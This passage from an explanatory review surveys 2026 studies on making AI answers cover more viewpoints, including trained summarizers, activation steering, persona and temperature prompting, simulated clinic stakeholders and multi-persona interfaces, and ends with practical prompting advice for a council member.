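The paper's headline result is that the trained 3-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-20B by 37 percent on ValuePrism, which also supplied the training examples. GPT-OSS-20B did better on OvertonBench, where people supplied the viewpoints. The ValuePrism comparison also put the untrained models at a disadvantage, because their prompt asked for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which are mostly topics rather than positions people hold.

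On the first question, training helped an 8-billion-parameter model cover more real viewpoints, but it still covered no more than GPT-5.4 did with a prompt. The study doesn't answer the second question, because its OvertonBench scores come from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the rewritten instructions described earlier, not from the people who hold the views.

The more practical gain may be brevity. The three smallest trained models wrote summaries averaging 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 897 for GPT-OSS-20B's answers, although this count excludes the list the trained models write first. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, one model's answers kept getting longer during training. Training on people's own decisions, as in the kidney study, would avoid machine-written viewpoints, but those decisions show what people chose, not why.

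### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers a model computes while it writes. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, use it to produce one draft for each of several values. A classifier first scores 31 values, such as benevolence, tradition, utilitarianism and karma, for their relevance to the question and keeps the top six. An open model then writes a separate draft for each, while software shifts its internal state:

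$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda_V v_V$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at one layer and one token, $v_V$ is a direction associated with value $V$, and $\lambda_V$ sets the strength of the shift. The researchers find $v_V$ by comparing the model's internal states on pairs of texts that differ only in their stance on that value. A second model then merges the six drafts into one answer. The second model can be closed, like ChatGPT, but steering requires access to a model's weights, so ordinary users can't do it.

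Each value gets a separate draft because steering one draft toward several values makes it unstable and dilutes each value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when ten models had to express named values at set strengths. The models responded unevenly, and one strong value tended to dominate the rest.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on health dilemmas, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024. The method raised the share of reference values that an answer covered from 21 to 36 percent on Llama 2 7B, and from 27 to 35 percent on ChatGPT. On both Qwen 2.5 models, however, an earlier method that prompts a model to play several personas covered more of these values.

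Choosing relevant values mattered less than one would expect from the method's design. On the six open models, coverage averaged 27 percent without the method, 35 percent with six values picked at random, and 37 percent with the six most relevant values. Random values therefore produced about four fifths of the gain, which suggests that most of it came from writing several drafts and merging them.

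The list of 31 values also doesn't correspond well to the views people hold. For a dilemma about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the classifier's six choices included achievement and harmfulness, though hardly anyone would defend harmfulness as a point of view. The list omits environmental protection and property rights, which were among the reference values for that case.

A version of the method that estimates how a population would divide provides better evidence on the first question. On a set of general benchmarks, the distance between Llama 2 13B's estimates and the reference distributions was 0.25 with steering and 0.38 with personas, where 0 would be a perfect match. The second question remains open. Two volunteers compared answers to 100 scenarios and judged the steered answer more pluralistic than the ordinary one in 84 percent of cases, but they did not judge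 whether it stated their own views well.

### Prompts that ask for variety

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared two simple ways of getting varied opinions from a model, raising the temperature and using persona prompts. They had five models write reviews of 100 books and compared these with real Goodreads reviews. The plain prompt ran at temperature 0.7 and the "hot" one at 1.5. Each persona prompt described a different reader.

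Software grouped the sentences in 1,000 human reviews of each book by meaning, so that each group represented one point, such as a complaint about the ending. The researchers then sorted each book's reviews by their mix of points into five groups, which they call perspectives. The table shows the percentage of human points and perspectives that appeared in each model's reviews.

| Model | Points: plain | Points: hot | Points: personas | Perspectives: plain | Perspectives: hot | Perspectives: personas |
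|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41 | 52 | 66 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 76 | 92 | 32 | 36 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72 | 77 | 98 | 29 | 29 | 34 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73 | 84 | 76 | 43 | 52 | 40 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 | 74 | 69 | 38 | 45 | 44 |

Both methods widened the range of points on every model. Personas worked better on the first three models and a higher temperature worked better on the two OLMo models, although Majer and colleagues write in one place that personas worked better on all five. A separate set of human reviews covered 98 percent of whole perspectives, and neither method came close to that. On OLMo 2 1B, personas slightly reduced the range of whole perspectives.

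Gemini's reviews made nearly every point that people made but combined them in only a few ways. Similarly, a hundred answers about the plaza could together mention cafés, parking, wheelchairs and fire engines, yet nearly all express mild support. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini's average star rating fell from 4.07 to 3.48, close to the human average of 3.52. But its ratings varied only about half as much as people's, so it wrote too few very positive or very negative reviews.

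This study answers the first question better than the others, because real readers wrote the comparison texts. Its evidence on the second is only indirect, since software matched the sentences and no reader judged whether a generated review sounded right. Persona prompts in the rulemaking study didn't reliably reproduce the claims of the group the model was playing, which is a reason for doubt. Majer and colleagues also measured variety across many reviews, but someone who asks a chatbot once gets only one answer.

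### Simulated stakeholders in a clinic

A developer could instead have copies of a model play the affected parties and discuss the decision. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the copies still hold their own priorities after such a discussion. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played the intake, provider and scheduler roles at an outpatient clinic. Each copy rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9, then revised its ratings over three rounds.

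In one version the copies saw only one another's ratings, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, the researchers used plain averaging, in which a formula moved each rating 35 percent of the way towards the group's mean in every round.

To check whether a role kept its priority, they converted each copy's ratings into shares of its total and calculated

$$\text{role score} = \text{own share for the role's criterion} - \text{average share the other two give it}$$

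Suppose the intake role gives waiting time 50 percent of its total importance, and the other two roles give it 40 and 30 percent. The intake role's score is 15 percentage points, because the other two average 35 percent. A score above zero means that a role still gives its own criterion more weight than the others do on average. The researchers tested three roles under four conditions, which produced 12 scores. The table shows how many were clearly above zero, clearly below zero, or unclear.

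| Stage | Priority kept | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging was bound to do well here, because it pulls all the ratings closer together without changing their order. But the result shows that a group can move towards agreement without anyone switching sides, which did not happen in the discussions.

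Boresta and colleagues measured agreement separately, by how far the copies' shares differed. Without a description of the clinic, discussion cut this spread from 0.061 to about 0.035. When the description showed high overtime, discussion roughly doubled the spread, from 0.022 to 0.045 with ratings alone and 0.043 with arguments. So the copies could disagree more after discussion while losing the priorities that were supposed to explain their disagreement. A council reading such a debate about the plaza might think it showed drivers arguing with wheelchair users, when neither simulated group was still arguing for its own priorities.

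The arguments showed few signs of a problem. In the second and third rounds, 96 percent of valid responses cited another copy's argument. But when the researchers raised the clinic's average waiting time, only 9 percent of responses cited that figure.

In a second experiment, models playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between plans for an emergency department. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Information about waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of their choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

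The study leaves the first two questions open. Boresta and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with those of real patients or staff, which they say was outside their scope. The clinic experiment had no patient role, and the intake role stood in for patients' interest in being seen promptly. The models were small, so larger ones may keep to their roles better. Until someone shows that they do, a developer has good reason to save what each simulated party says before the discussion begins.

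### Several personas on one screen

Most of these methods end by merging the perspectives into a single text. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multi-persona interface that keeps them separate. A user asks one question and sees replies from several personas, either side by side or behind buttons that show and hide them. The same model would typically write all the replies. In the plaza example, a merchant, a wheelchair user and a fire officer might each get a column, and the council member would have to compare them.

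*TruthSplit* (2026) describes a working tool with some of these features. The tool extracts the claims from a text, shows on a dashboard where different worldviews agree and disagree about them, and lets the user question a chatbot that argues from one chosen worldview.

Supporters of interfaces that show several perspectives argue that a finished answer leaves the user nothing to work out. Ghosh and colleagues point out that researchers have evaluated most work on pluralistic AI with automated scores or expert ratings instead of user studies. An earlier draft of *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* says there is very little evidence about what people do with such interfaces over time.

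The closest user studies in the draft give mixed evidence. In one, with 94 university students, those who used a chatbot that asked Socratic questions scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking. But that chatbot had a single voice, so the result is evidence for making users think, not for showing them several personas. In another study, groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars, and larger groups shifted them more. Younger people and those with less education were easier to influence.

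The second result suggests a risk that a council member who sees three of four columns favoring the plaza may take that for a majority, although one model wrote all four. Putting viewpoints in separate columns also doesn't make them real or well stated. An interface could help with the third question, but only if the text in the columns does well on the first two. A trial would need to give some people columns and others a single answer containing the same viewpoints, then compare their decisions.

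### What a user can do now

A council member can't retrain or steer a chatbot, but can change what they ask it. "Supported" in this table means a study found wider coverage, not better decisions.

| What to do | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for everyone affected, what each has at stake and what is unknown, before asking for a recommendation | Supported | The five-part prompt led four models to name more parties and state more doubts |
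| Ask before giving your own opinion | Supported | Models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had stated a belief |
| Put the same question to chatbots from different companies | Supported | Eight models from 2025 or earlier together covered far more viewpoints than any one of them |
| Ask who would object to the recommendation, and why | Untested | Models can list many considerations that their answers leave out, but no study here tried this question |
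| Ask for each party's position separately, without a debate | Untested | Simulated clinic staff had distinct priorities before they talked and mostly lost them afterwards |
| Ask the chatbot to speak as a particular group | Doubtful | In the rulemaking study, personas added points but often not that group's own |

Asking about objections takes one sentence: "Who would have good reason to object to this, and what would they say?" This also suits someone who wants a recommendation, because the question comes after the recommendation and doesn't turn the answer into a survey of views.

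People can also use such questions as a checklist for their own thinking. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, told people to consider different stakeholders, counterarguments, risks and alternative perspectives, then to write their conclusion in their own words. One group could choose whether to use a chatbot, and the other had to use one. Both groups got the same checklist, so comparing them can't show whether the checklist helps.

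These requests don't show whether local wheelchair users would say what the chatbot says on their behalf. The council member can find out by showing the paragraph to one of them and asking what is wrong with it.
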